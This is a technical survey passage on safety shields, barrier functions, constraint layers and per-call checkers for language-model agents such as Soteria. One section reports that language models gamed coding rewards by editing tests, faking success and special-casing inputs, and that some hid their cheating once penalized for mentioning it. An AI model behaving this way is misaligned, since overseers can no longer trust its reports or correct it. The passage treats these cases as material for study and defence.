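The shield can act before the agent, by giving it a list of safe actions, or after it, by replacing an unsafe choice. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates the two guarantees of these classical shields. A system that starts in a safe state never violates the rule, however long it runs, and the shield never interferes with an agent that would have obeyed the rule anyway. Both guarantees assume the world model is correct.

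### Barrier functions and BarrierNet

A *control barrier function* does a similar job for continuous motion. It is a function $b$ of the state that is nonnegative inside the safe set and negative outside. The controller must choose actions that satisfy

$$\dot b \ge -k\,b,$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate of change of $b$ and $k$ is a positive number. The closer $b$ is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

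For the car, a suitable function is the spare distance, $b = d - v^2/10$. If $a$ is the acceleration, then $\dot b = -v(1 + a/5)$, and the condition becomes

$$a \le 5\left(\frac{k\,b}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $k = 1$ and a speed of 20 m/s, the highest permitted acceleration is 0 at 60 metres, −2.5 m/s² at 50 metres and −5 m/s² (full braking) at 40 metres. The limit is linear in $a$, so a quadratic program can find the permitted acceleration closest to the one a network proposes. If the network proposes 1 m/s² at 50 metres, the program returns −2.5 m/s².

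*BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) makes this quadratic program a trainable layer, much like OptNet, and lets the barrier condition adapt to the environment. In the car example, training could adjust $k$. With $k = 2$, the car could still accelerate at 5 m/s² at 60 metres, but would have to brake harder later. The safety proof holds for any positive $k$, so training can change the driving style without affecting the guarantee. Xiao and colleagues tested the layer on merging traffic and on robot navigation in two and three dimensions.

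A designer who did not know the formula for stopping distance might start from $d$ itself. Acceleration affects the speed first and the distance only later, so BarrierNet uses a chain of conditions:

$$\psi_1 = \dot d + k_1 d, \qquad \psi_2 = \dot\psi_1 + k_2\,\psi_1 \ge 0.$$

*Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that if $\psi_2$ is never negative and $\psi_1$ starts nonnegative, then $\psi_1$ stays nonnegative. By the same argument, $d$ also stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative.

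The chain does not account for the limits of the brakes. With $k_1 = k_2 = 1$, the condition for the car is $a \le d - 2v$. At 40 metres and 20 m/s, this allows the car to continue without braking, even though it must start braking there to stop in time. At 30 metres and the same speed, the condition requires braking at 10 m/s², which the car cannot do, so the quadratic program has no solution. *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* acknowledges that the safety condition and the control limits can conflict. The guarantee therefore holds only if the program has a solution at every moment. It also assumes continuous control, but a car at 20 m/s travels 2 metres between updates if its computer adjusts the brakes every tenth of a second.

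Finding a good barrier function is difficult for complicated systems. *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* (Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2022) notes that it is usually possible to find a cautious one that covers only part of the safe set, and trains a network to enlarge that part. The learned function did not guarantee safety during training, so a separate predictive controller was used to keep the system safe. The two test systems were small, a simple model of motion and a ball balanced on a beam. A barrier function used as a separate filter can also be short-sighted. *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports better performance when the safety layer is included in training.

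### How a crash can leave the theorem true

Suppose the car's sensor reads 45 metres when the true distance is 38. At 20 m/s, the shield calculates that there are 5 metres to spare and lets the car continue, but the car is already 2 metres past the last point at which it could have stopped in time. If the sensor keeps reading 7 metres too high, a shield that intervenes as late as possible will start full braking at a true distance of 33 metres, and the car will hit the wall at $\sqrt{400 - 330}$, or about 8.4 m/s.

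The shield's theorem is still true. It guarantees that the car will not crash if the distance reading is correct and the brakes deliver 5 m/s², but here the reading was wrong. Even with a perfect sensor, the shield would intervene too late on a wet road where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², because the car would need 50 metres to stop.

### Allowing a small risk

Often no action is risk-free, or restricting the agent to risk-free actions would prevent it from doing its job, so probabilistic shields allow some risk. They use a *Markov decision process*, a world model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) tested such shields in Pac-Man and in a simulated warehouse with service robots. The shielded agents broke the safety rules less often than unshielded ones and performed better.

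Heck and colleagues show that the δ-shield, a common type of shield, does not limit the total risk. It compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it if the risk is too many times higher. Suppose a run has three steps. The last carries an unavoidable 10% risk of failure, and each of the first two offers a choice between a harmless action and one with a 10% risk. Choosing one risky action raises the total risk from the minimum of 10% to 19%, so a shield that permits up to double the minimum will allow it. But the shield will allow a risky action at both steps, for a total risk of $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27.1%.

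Heck and colleagues prove that for any permitted risk strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield of the usual kind can both enforce the limit and never interfere with an agent that stays within it. Suppose a robot enters one of two corridors at random, each with a shortcut that always causes a crash, and the permitted risk is 50%. An agent that would take the shortcut in only one corridor is within the limit, while one that would take it in both crashes every time. When the agent tries to take the first shortcut, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other corridor. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it may be interfering with an acceptable agent. If it allows the shortcut, it must block the one in the other corridor, which interferes with an agent that would take only the second shortcut.

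Their own shields keep the first guarantee and weaken the second. The online version starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it permits the blocked actions that would keep the worst-case total risk within the limit. It must wait until then because updating during an episode could allow unsafe behaviour. The guarantee covers runs of any length but requires the exact transition probabilities.

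In a simulated drone delivery with a risk limit of 20%, an agent that ignored safety crashed with probability 24%. A version of the δ-shield allowed all of the agent's actions, so the risk stayed at 24%. The classical shield reduced the risk to zero but allowed only 21% of the actions. The online shield allowed 54% and reduced the risk to about 16%. In the largest environment, which had 87,000 states, the online shield could check more than 900 actions per second.

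### Estimating the probabilities from data

Engineers rarely know the exact probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates them by trying every action in every state many times in a simulator. It calculates a range for each probability and designs the shield for the worst values in these ranges. If an action never fails in 10 trials, a standard 95% interval still allows a failure rate of up to 31%. After 20,000 trials without failure, the upper limit is about 0.02%. The paper's ranges are wider because they must all be correct at once with 95% confidence.

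The shield keeps a *violation budget*, the probability of failure it can still allow. With each action, the agent outputs a proposed budget for each possible next state. Suppose the current budget is 5%, and an action leads to state A with probability 0.9 and state B with probability 0.1. Assigning 3% to A and 23% to B uses the whole budget, since 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%. But if the probability of B could be as high as 0.2, the worst-case total is 7%, and the shield rejects the choice.

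In these declarations, the agent commits in advance to a division of the risk, which gives the shield information it lacks in the corridor example. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy (rule for choosing actions) the shield accepts stays within the risk limit over runs of any length, and that, under further conditions, the shield still allows policies with nearly the best reward. With 95% confidence in the data, the safety guarantee applies to the real environment. The guarantee requires a finite model of everything relevant to safety, and either a list of the possible transitions or a known minimum probability for them.

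The tests covered media streaming, a grid with bombs and versions of Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action and state. Shields built from single estimates of the probabilities often missed the safety target when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met the target, but one version of Pac-Man had too few samples at first to build a shield. Each test measured safety on only 15 episodes, repeated for three training runs, which is too few to confirm a failure rate of a few percent, so the proof is stronger evidence than the tests.

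Hashimoto and colleagues study continuous states, where trying every state is impossible. They assume that the probabilities are linear in a known set of features, and calculate states from which the system can stay safe for $N$ steps with a chosen probability. Their proof uses separate data for each step. They caution that repeatedly updating the shield from the same data is practical but doesn't provide the full guarantee.

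### Shields that cannot trust their sensors

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) replaces a single sensor reading with a set of possible states. *Conformal prediction* chooses the set so that it contains the true state with a stated probability, such as 95%, on new data from the same source as the calibration data. The shield then allows only actions that are safe in every state in the set. For the car, a reading of 45 metres might become a range from 37 to 53 metres. No action is safe at 37 metres, so the shield blocks every action and is *stuck*. The car then needs a fallback, such as braking as hard as it can.

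The shield also changes which states the car visits, so the calibration data may no longer be representative. Scarbro and colleagues' theorem assumes perfect perception, a safe starting state and no stuck states, and they leave a guarantee for imperfect perception to future work. If each permitted action has a risk of at most $\lambda$, the risk over $n$ steps is at most $1 - (1 - \lambda)^n$. With a $\lambda$ of 0.1, this limit is 96% after 30 steps, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. They tested the shield in a 15-state simulation of a robot following the centre line of a taxiway. Larger prediction sets led to fewer failures but left the robot stuck more often.

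In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) prove a guarantee for imperfect perception. They estimate how often the sensor makes each kind of error in each state and calculate a range for each rate. These rates do not depend on how often the system visits a state, so they still hold when the shield changes the system's route, although a change in the weather could alter them.

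The shield uses the ranges to track how probable each state is. In one example, the first of two states has a probability between 40% and 60%. The sensor then gives a signal that occurs 70% to 90% of the time in the first state and 20% to 40% of the time in the second. This raises the probability of the first state to between 54% and 87%. If an action is safe only in that state, a shield that requires 60% certainty must block it, because the probability could be as low as 54%.

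Let $\beta$ be the required certainty and $\gamma$ the minimum probability that an action considered safe keeps the system in the safe set for one step. With a chosen level of confidence in the data, the system stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$. This assumes that the world model is exact and that the true error rates lie within their ranges. In all the experiments, $\gamma$ was 1, and the highest $\beta$ was 0.95. Even with that $\beta$, the guaranteed minimum probability of staying safe over the 20 steps of the taxiing test is only 36%.

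The results were usually better than the guarantee, but far from safe. The table shows the settings with the fewest failures, each tested in 200 runs.

| Shield | Taxiing, 16 states: failed; stuck; finished safely | Avoiding obstacles, 50 states: failed; stuck; finished safely |
|---|---|---|
| Single estimate of each error rate | 35.5%; 15.5%; 49% | 16%; 52%; 32% |
| Full ranges, with the guarantee | 25.5%; 21.5%; 53% | 6%; 80%; 14% |
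| Sampled from the ranges, no guarantee | 26.5%; 26.5%; 47% | 8%; 86%; 6% |

The guaranteed version was too slow for the two larger environments, which had 82 and 344 states. Scarbro and Mangal also compared it with the conformal shield, using that shield's taxiing data. At its lowest failure rate, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the guaranteed version failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%.

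### Keeping a backup policy ready

Goodall and Belardinelli's system, RECREG, trains one policy to earn reward and a backup policy to stay safe. Before allowing an action from the first policy, the shield estimates the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy for the rest of the run. If the risk is above the limit for that step, the backup policy acts instead. For the car, the shield checks that full braking after the action would still keep it safe.

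Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem requires that the limits for all steps add up to at most $\varepsilon$ and that the backup policy's initial risk be below $\varepsilon$. These conditions do not guarantee the theorem's conclusion that the total risk is at most $\varepsilon$. For example, let $\varepsilon$ be 10%, with a limit of 5% for each of two steps. At the first step, every action has a 9% risk, so the backup policy acts. At the second, the backup policy has no risk, but the agent chooses an action with a 4.9% risk, which the shield allows. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.049, or about 13.5%. The theorem needs a stronger condition, for instance that the backup policy's initial risk and all the step limits together add up to at most $\varepsilon$.

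RECREG also assumes that any excessive risk shows up within a fixed number of steps, as it does for a car too close to an obstacle to stop. If the transition probabilities are known, the guarantee applies from the start of training. Otherwise, the system must first try every action in every state many times. For 100 states, a horizon of 20 steps and an error allowance of 0.01, the formula gives 400 million tries of each action in each state, not counting a constant and a logarithmic factor. A third version learns the risks directly, and its guarantee holds only once learning has converged.

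With known probabilities, RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield, an earlier method that divides a risk budget among next states, in all four test environments. The media-streaming test required 96% safety; RECREG measured slightly below that at 95.1%, and ProbShield measured 99.0%. The bomb grid required 99%; RECREG reached 99.7% and ProbShield 98.5%. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the shortfalls to sampling error. They also applied RECREG to Seaquest, with screen images as input and a learned world model. Violations were rare, but the guarantee holds in this setting only if the learned model is accurate enough.

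| Shield | Guarantee | Length of run | Main assumptions | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | No violations | Any | Correct world model and state readings | 87,000 states |
| Barrier function | No violations | Any | Exact equations of motion and state; a solution at every moment | Merging traffic; robots in 3D |
| Heck and colleagues, online | Risk below a chosen limit | Any | Exact probabilities and state readings | 87,000 states |
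| Robust | Risk below a chosen limit, with 95% confidence in the data | Any | Finite safety model; correct state readings | Pac-Man and other small environments |
| Conformal | None proved for imperfect perception | None | Not applicable | 15 states |
| Interval ranges | Safe with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$, with chosen confidence in the data | $H$ steps | Exact world model; error rates within their ranges | 50 states |
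| RECREG | Risk at most the backup policy's initial risk plus the step limits | Any | Correct risk estimates; danger visible within a fixed horizon | Small grids; Seaquest without a full guarantee |

### Repairing rules that leave no permitted action

A shield can also fail because its rules conflict. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, every action breaks one of the rules, and the original guarantee no longer applies.

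Their specifications use GR(1), a part of temporal logic that states assumptions about the environment and what the system must do if they hold. It can express safety and liveness. Solving the game can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula for full temporal logic, but takes polynomial time for GR(1). The shield keeps the liveness goals achievable but does not force the agent to pursue them.

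When an assumption fails, the system pauses the agent. A learning program weakens the assumption to fit what happened, and a solver checks whether the rules can still be satisfied. If they cannot, the program weakens the rules too. In the mine, the program changes the first rule so that the pump must run when the water is high and there is no methane. For the water to go down eventually, the specification also has to assume that methane will repeatedly be absent for two steps in a row.

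In tests where high water and methane could occur together, the repaired shield complied in every run, while a fixed shield with the original rules never did. A fixed controller built from the repaired rules also complied every time, but earned less reward (−1,018, versus −765 for the learning agent with the repaired shield). In the original model of Seaquest, oxygen ran out at a constant rate, but in the test it ran out twice as fast below a certain level. The fixed shield failed every time, while the repaired one always prevented the submarine from running out of oxygen, partly by dropping goals that the submarine could no longer reach safely.

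These success rates measure compliance with the repaired rules, not the original ones. Dropping the duty to pump during a methane leak is sensible, but the water may keep rising. If that duty was a hard constraint, a person should approve the change before the system resumes.

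## Which guarantees survive end-to-end training

Training adjusts a network's weights many thousands of times, and nobody can predict their final values. A guarantee by construction must therefore hold whatever values the weights take. The argument that it does has the same form for solver layers, restricted distributions and shields, and rests on four premises.

### Why training cannot break the guarantee

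Let $N_\theta(x)$ be the raw output of a network with weights $\theta$. Let $S(x, r)$ be the solver's answer when the input is $x$ and the raw output is $r$.

1. The feasible set $C(x)$ depends on the input but not on the weights.
2. $C(x)$ is never empty.
3. The solver's answer $S(x, r)$ is in $C(x)$ for every input $x$ and every raw output $r$.
4. The system uses $S(x, r)$ as its output and does not change it afterwards.

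To prove the guarantee, take any weights $\theta$ and any input $x$. The network produces some raw output $r = N_\theta(x)$. The solver returns a point of $C(x)$ whatever $r$ is, and the system outputs that point, so

$$f_\theta(x) = S(x, N_\theta(x)) \in C(x).$$

The weights affect only $r$, and premise 3 covers every $r$. The result therefore holds before, during and after training, even if the data are poor, the loss is wrong or someone has tampered with the weights. Min and Azizan prove HardNet's guarantee this way, and their proof allows any function in place of the network.

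No solver can return a member of an empty set, so premise 3 implies premise 2. Checking them separately still helps distinguish a faulty specification, which leaves the set empty, from a faulty solver, which returns a wrong answer. The proof also assumes that $r$ consists of finite real numbers. If training diverges and the weights become undefined, the projection is undefined too.

### Constraints that the network learns

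Amos and Kolter tested a layer whose constraints do depend on the weights. They trained it on 4 × 4 Sudoku, in which every row, column and 2 × 2 box must contain the digits 1 to 4. The training data included 9,000 puzzles and their solutions, but not the rules. The layer represented the board as 64 numbers, one for each possible digit in each cell, and the digit with the largest number was the cell's answer. A fixed constraint kept the numbers nonnegative, and all the other constraints were trainable equalities $Ay = b$. Such equalities can express the rules of Sudoku, for example by requiring the four numbers for the digit 3 in the top row to add up to 1.

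The layer started with no knowledge of the game, but learned most of the correct constraints within three passes through the data. It did much better on 1,000 new puzzles than a ten-layer convolutional network, which overfitted its training puzzles. However, a hard constraint requires all of the rules to be exactly right.

Suppose a layer for two power stations learns $y_1 + 0.98\,y_2 = 100$ instead of $y_1 + y_2 = 100$. The schedule (51, 50) satisfies the learned equation but produces 101 megawatts instead of the required 100. In the Sudoku layer, only the fixed ban on negative numbers is guaranteed to hold. The learned equalities are supported only by a test score, and further training can change them. Even the correct equalities would not guarantee a valid solution, because they allow fractions such as ½ for two digits in the same cell, and choosing the digit with the largest value in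 each cell can then break a rule.

An engineer could freeze the learned constraints and prove that every answer they allow obeys the true rules. But the proof requires the true rules in written form, and an engineer who has them can usually put them into the layer directly.

Premise 1 is stricter than necessary, because a layer may use a trainable set $C_\theta(x)$ if that set lies inside $C(x)$ for all weights. BarrierNet does this with its trainable braking parameter $k$, as long as the software keeps $k$ positive.

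### Empty sets, unfinished solvers and later changes

Training does not affect whether $C(x)$ is empty, but experiments often avoid empty sets by design. Min and Azizan, for example, chose the limits in their optimization benchmark so that every input had a feasible answer. In real use, someone has to decide what the system does when no feasible answer exists.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) makes that choice explicit. Its Python library, TempestPy, calculates the risk of each action, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above a limit. If every action is above the limit, the shield allows the least risky ones, which is a reasonable fallback but does not enforce the limit. For example, if the limit is 5% and the only two actions have risks of 30% and 40%, the shield allows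 the one with a 30% risk.

A limit on the risk of each action may also leave the total risk dependent on training. Under a limit of 1% per action, an agent that takes one action at that limit fails 1% of the time, while an agent that takes 20, with independent risks, fails about 18% of the time. The limit holds for any weights, but how often the agent takes actions at that limit depends on what it has learned.

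Similarly, when Pinet's solver stops early, the remaining violation of the inequalities depends on the raw output. In the earlier example with two outputs, (8, 5) gives a feasible answer in the first round, while (12, 4) needs many rounds to come close to one. Training can move the raw output from (8, 5) to (12, 4), which can change the size of the violation.

Grontas and colleagues choose the number of rounds by projecting 150 random points that stand in for the network's outputs. They found that running more rounds at inference than in training reduced violations without harming solution quality, which is good evidence that the method is stable. But a guarantee for all weights needs either an error bound that covers every possible raw output or a check of each answer before use.

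A single line of code that rounds a layer's output can make premise 4 fail. If the layer divides ten vehicles equally among three zones, each zone gets 3.33. A dispatch program that rounds each number to 3 sends out nine vehicles, which breaks the rule that all ten must be in service.

### Feasible answers can still be bad

All four premises can hold for a useless system, such as a scheduler that always runs the more expensive power station first. Hard constraints improve accuracy mainly when they supply information that the data lack. HardNet's large advantage on the curve with forbidden regions was measured outside the range of the training data. When Min and Azizan repeated the experiment with training data from the whole range, HardNet's mean squared error was 0.06 and the plain network's was 0.04. HardNet still had no violations, while the plain network's largest violation averaged 0.73.

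### Why gradients vanish where constraints bind

Enforcing a constraint can also make it harder for a network to learn. Suppose an output may not exceed 0.9, its raw value is 1.2, and its target is 0.5. The constraint layer returns 0.9, which is still 0.4 too high. Lowering the raw value to 1.1 would leave the result at 0.9, so the gradient is zero. Training on this example alone stops, even though the target satisfies the constraint.

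Min and Azizan give the general condition for HardNet. With constraints $Ay \le b$, the Jacobian of the layer is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial r} = I - A^{+} V A,$$

where $V$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each constraint that the raw output violates and a 0 for each of the others. The training signal disappears completely when the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$ is a weighted sum of the violated rows of $A$. A zero gradient is correct if the best feasible answer is on the limit, since training should stop there. It is a problem if the best answer is inside.

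In a small demonstration with the limit of 0.9, Min and Azizan trained a network on one data point, and it got stuck in this way. Adding a second data point freed it, because the two points share weights and the update for one also moved the raw output for the other. Raising the learning rate tenfold also worked. In their optimization experiment, Min and Azizan used another remedy: they trained with penalties for the first 100 passes through the data, then switched the layer on. These remedies often help, but none ensures that the gradient stays nonzero.

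### Soft-radial projection

Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, change the layer itself so that different raw outputs never give the same answer. Their method starts from an *anchor* $u_0$, a fixed point strictly inside a convex feasible set. For a raw output $u$ outside the set, let $q(u)$ be the point where the straight line from the anchor to $u$ crosses the boundary. For $u$ inside the set, $q(u) = u$. The layer returns

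$$p(u) = u_0 + \rho\!\left(\|u - u_0\|^2\right)\,\bigl(q(u) - u_0\bigr),$$

where the function $\rho$ increases smoothly from a positive value towards 1 but never reaches it.

One suitable choice for an output between −1 and 1, with the anchor at 0, is $\rho(s) = 0.5 + 0.5\,s/(s+1)$. Ordinary projection maps both 2 and 3 to 1. Soft-radial projection maps them to 0.9 and 0.95, so the loss can still differ between them.

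Schneider and Kuhn prove that $p$ maps the whole space one to one onto the interior of the feasible set, and that both $p$ and its inverse are continuous. The layer preserves the direction from the anchor, and along each direction a larger raw distance always gives a larger final distance, so different raw outputs never give the same feasible answer. They also prove that the Jacobian exists almost everywhere and is invertible wherever it exists, so at those points the gradient with respect to the raw output is zero only if the gradient with respect to the feasible answer is zero. The layer also keeps the universal approximation property.

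The gradient can still become very small. In the example, the slope of $p$ is 0.08 at a raw output of 2 but only about 0.001 at 10. The layer also never quite reaches the boundary, where the best answer often lies. A raw output of 10 gives about 0.995, and getting closer to 1 requires larger raw outputs, where the gradient is even smaller.

Schneider and Kuhn compared five layers on two tasks, with five training runs each. The first task was to divide money among 11 assets, with at most 25% in any one. They measured performance on this task by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. The second task was to distribute a fleet of vehicles over 150 zones, with at most 10% of the fleet in each. RAYEN, an earlier layer, moves infeasible outputs towards an interior point until they reach the boundary. DC3 and HardNet had to be adapted to these constraints.

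| Layer | Sharpe ratio (standard deviation) | Time for portfolio task | Ride demand served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary projection | 0.44 (0.13) | 5.8 ms | 72% |
| DC3 | 0.25 (0.18) | 8.4 ms | 84% |
| HardNet | 0.46 (0.21) | 6.9 ms | 84% |
| RAYEN | 0.60 (0.06) | 0.7 ms | 84% |
| Soft-radial projection | 0.70 (0.06) | 0.8 ms | 84% |

The portfolio result favours soft-radial projection, but better gradients may not be the only reason. The layer pulls every answer towards its anchor. If the anchor is an equal split among the assets, this pull encourages diversification and little trading. The method did trade less than all the others.

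In the ride-sharing task, four layers tied, including RAYEN and HardNet, both of which lose gradients. Ordinary projection may have done worse because it can lose the gradient in many directions at once, and in every direction at a corner of the feasible set. RAYEN loses it only along the line to its interior point.

### Enforcing constraints during training or afterwards

The proof of the guarantee does not depend on when the solver is added, so a layer added after training gives the same guarantee as one present from the start, though its answers may be worse.

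Grontas and colleagues illustrate this with a loss whose unconstrained minimum is at $y = x + 2$ and the constraint $y \le x$. A network trained without the constraint learns $x + 2$, which projection then changes to $x$. But the best feasible answer is $x - 2$, a different local minimum of the loss. Some problems can't be trained without constraints. For example, if the objective is to maximize $y$, only a constraint keeps the output from growing without bound.

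After eight seconds of training on the nonconvex problems with 100 variables, the network trained with Pinet was 0.2% short of the optimum on average. A network trained with penalties and projected only at test time was 2.2% short. Their constraint violations were the same. Longer training reduced the Pinet network's gap further but not the other network's.

Training with the layer does not always matter this much. With CASPER on the Warcraft maps, it made almost no difference. HardNet's vehicle controller scored much better than the standard safe controller, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of training with the layer, because the standard controller applied its safety filter to a preset plan that ignored the obstacles rather than to a network trained to reduce the cost. A cleaner test would have added the filter to a network trained without the layer.

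The timing of a shield also determines whether the agent is safe while it learns. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross a slippery grid beside lava, with risk limits of 1% and 0.1%. The shielded agents soon earned high rewards with few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training. In a second grid with a patrolling opponent, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

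A shield added after training may have to override the agent constantly, as the classical shield did in the drone simulation by Heck and colleagues. An agent trained with the shield can learn to plan around the blocked actions.

### Removing the enforcement or changing the constraints

Training a network with a projection layer does little to make its raw outputs feasible. If two outputs must sum to 10 and each must lie between 0 and 7, the raw outputs (8, 5) and (18, 15) both project to (6.5, 3.5), so they have the same loss. If someone later removes the layer to save time, many outputs may violate the constraints. When Konathala and colleagues removed CASPER, most paths on the larger Warcraft maps did so.

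Shields create the same dependence in two ways. A shield that hides unsafe actions prevents the agent from learning what those actions lead to. A shield that replaces unsafe actions can teach the agent that they are good. For example, if the agent chooses to accelerate but the shield brakes instead, the learning program may credit the good result to accelerating. The agent may learn to prefer accelerating, which is harmless only while the shield is present. Pranger and Könighofer warn of this bias in the learning signal but did not test their agents with the shields removed. The guarantee holds however the weights change, but is lost if someone deletes the layer or shield from the software.

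Changing the constraints is safer than removing them. If an engineer enters a new limit, the proof applies to the new feasible set immediately, as long as the set is not empty and the solver can handle it. The quality of the answers may still suffer. With a limit of 7, the raw outputs (12, 4) and (7.5, 3) both give (7, 3), so training does not favor either one. If the limit rises to 8, they give (8, 2) and (7.25, 2.75) respectively, and nothing in the training determined which the network would produce. Varying the limits during training and giving them to the network as inputs would address this.

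Some methods also need new preparation. Soft-radial projection needs an anchor inside the new set. TempestPy stores the risk of every action, so the acceptable risk is easy to change, but changing the safety rule or the world model requires recalculating the risks.

### Optimization of what the constraints leave free

A constraint rules out only some ways of reducing the loss. The remaining ways do no harm if the loss measures exactly what people want. Otherwise, training favours whichever of them reduces the loss most, even if people don't want it. Suppose a company trains a refund agent to maximize customer satisfaction and limits each refund to 100. The agent may learn to answer a complaint about 300 with three refunds of 100. Each refund satisfies the constraint, but the company still loses the 300 it wanted to protect.

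Reinforcement learning on programming tasks produced many examples in 2025 and 2026. Developers rewarded language models when their programs passed automatic tests, and some models learned to pass without solving the task. Their methods correspond to different premises of the proof:

- Some models edited or deleted the tests. The constraints then depended on the system under training, which violates premise 1.
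- Some wrote programs that ended early and reported success before the tests had run. The checker then accepted answers outside the feasible set, which violates premise 3.
- Some wrote programs that recognized the test inputs and returned the expected answers. This violates no premise, because the tests were the specification and the programs satisfied it.

Developers can prevent the first two by running the tests where the model cannot change them and by confirming that every test finished. The third requires a better specification, such as hidden tests or a proof that the program is correct for all inputs. Penalizing visible cheating is less dependable. In some experiments, models penalized for writing about their plans to cheat kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

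Proof checkers are much harder to fool than tests because they accept a proof only if every step follows. The weak point is then the statement being proved. If its assumptions contradict each other, a model can prove any conclusion from them, and the checker will correctly accept the proof.

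## Solvers that check the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model writes a *tool call*, which names a tool and its arguments, such as "refund, order 512, amount 80". Another program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next call. Because the model doesn't run the tool itself, a checker outside the model can compare each call with formal rules before the tool runs. If the call breaks a rule, the checker blocks it and returns an error message.

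Even rare errors add up over many steps. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* that Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon's cloud division AWS, gave the example of an agent that goes wrong in 0.1% of its steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without one is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37% (Garman rounded it to 35%). An outside checker can check every step, but it prevents only the errors that break a written rule.

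No gradient passes through the checker, and developers can retrain or replace the model without weakening the check. If doing nothing breaks no rule, the checker can always choose no action as a permitted answer. Developers must still make sure that every action passes through the checker. An agent that has a refund tool but can also find the password to the payment database can pay without being checked. Constrained decoding cannot replace the checker, because many rules depend on facts outside the text of the request.

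### A rule about cancelled flights

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, built a system that checks an agent's plan in advance and then checks each call as well. One of their test agents handles airline reservations. Before it cancels a reservation, it must confirm that the passenger has not already flown any of the flights. The formal rule concerns the *trace*, the list of all tool calls so far with their arguments and results:

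$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel} \;\; \exists d \in \text{NoFlown}: \quad d \prec c, \quad d.\text{reservation} = c.\text{reservation}, \quad d.\text{result} = \text{true}.$$

Before each cancellation, there must be a check on the same reservation that returns "true", meaning that no flight has been flown. A checker given only the cancellation call could not enforce this rule. Other rules restrict where a value can come from. For example, a refund amount must come from a lookup of the reservation, so the model cannot make one up.

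The formula does not limit the time between the check and the cancellation. If a flight departs in between, the agent can satisfy the formula and still cancel a reservation that the passenger has partly used.

### Verifying the plan

The model writes a plan in a small programming language before it calls any tools. The plan is a *transition system*, a set of states connected by transitions. Each transition makes at most one tool call and may have a condition. Here is a faulty plan for cancelling a reservation.

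1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise, refuse and stop.
4. Cancel the reservation and stop.

Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language whose verifier uses the SMT solver Z3 to prove statements about a program for all possible inputs. The translation adds records that exist only for the proof, including a numbered log of the calls to each relevant tool. At every point where the plan can stop, Dafny must prove that each entry in the cancellation log has a matching earlier entry in the log of flown checks. In this plan the second log is always empty, so the proof fails on the path that cancels. Soteria sends the error to the model, which can revise the plan up to eight times.

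For the proof to succeed, the plan must include the flown check as a new step and must not cancel when the check returns "false", because Dafny has to verify the plan for every result the check might return.

Dafny also proves that each call meets the tool's stated requirements, such as a positive payment amount, and that the plan cannot get stuck. A plan that covered bookings less than or more than 24 hours old, but not exactly 24 hours old, would fail the second check. Plans may not contain loops.

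To keep plans short, Soteria has a library of verified *sub-plans* for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. The proof for the main plan relies only on each sub-plan's guarantees, not on its internal steps. In a test on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

### Monitoring each call

A verified plan guarantees compliance only if the agent follows it, and the model can still choose other calls. Sometimes every attempt at verification fails, and Soteria then uses the best partly verified plan. A monitor therefore checks each call before it runs by adding it to the trace and evaluating the rules. If the agent looks up a reservation and immediately tries to cancel it, the monitor finds no flown check in the trace, blocks the call and reports the missing check to the agent. The agent can then run the check and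 try again.

The monitor doesn't need a solver. Dafny has to account for every result a tool might return, but the monitor has the actual results and can go through the list of past calls. This takes negligible time compared with running the language model and avoids solver timeouts like those in AGDecode.

A monitor cannot enforce every rule by blocking calls. In one set of tasks, an agent that writes a file must later read it back, which is a liveness property. The monitor can detect at the end of the task that the agent never read the file, but it cannot make the agent read it. Some other rules depend on a tool's result, so the monitor can evaluate them fully only after the tool has run.

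Soteria also has a strict mode, which permits only the calls that a fully verified plan allows next. It would block a customer's harmless request to look up a second reservation in the middle of a cancellation. The experiments used the more flexible mode.

### What the experiments found

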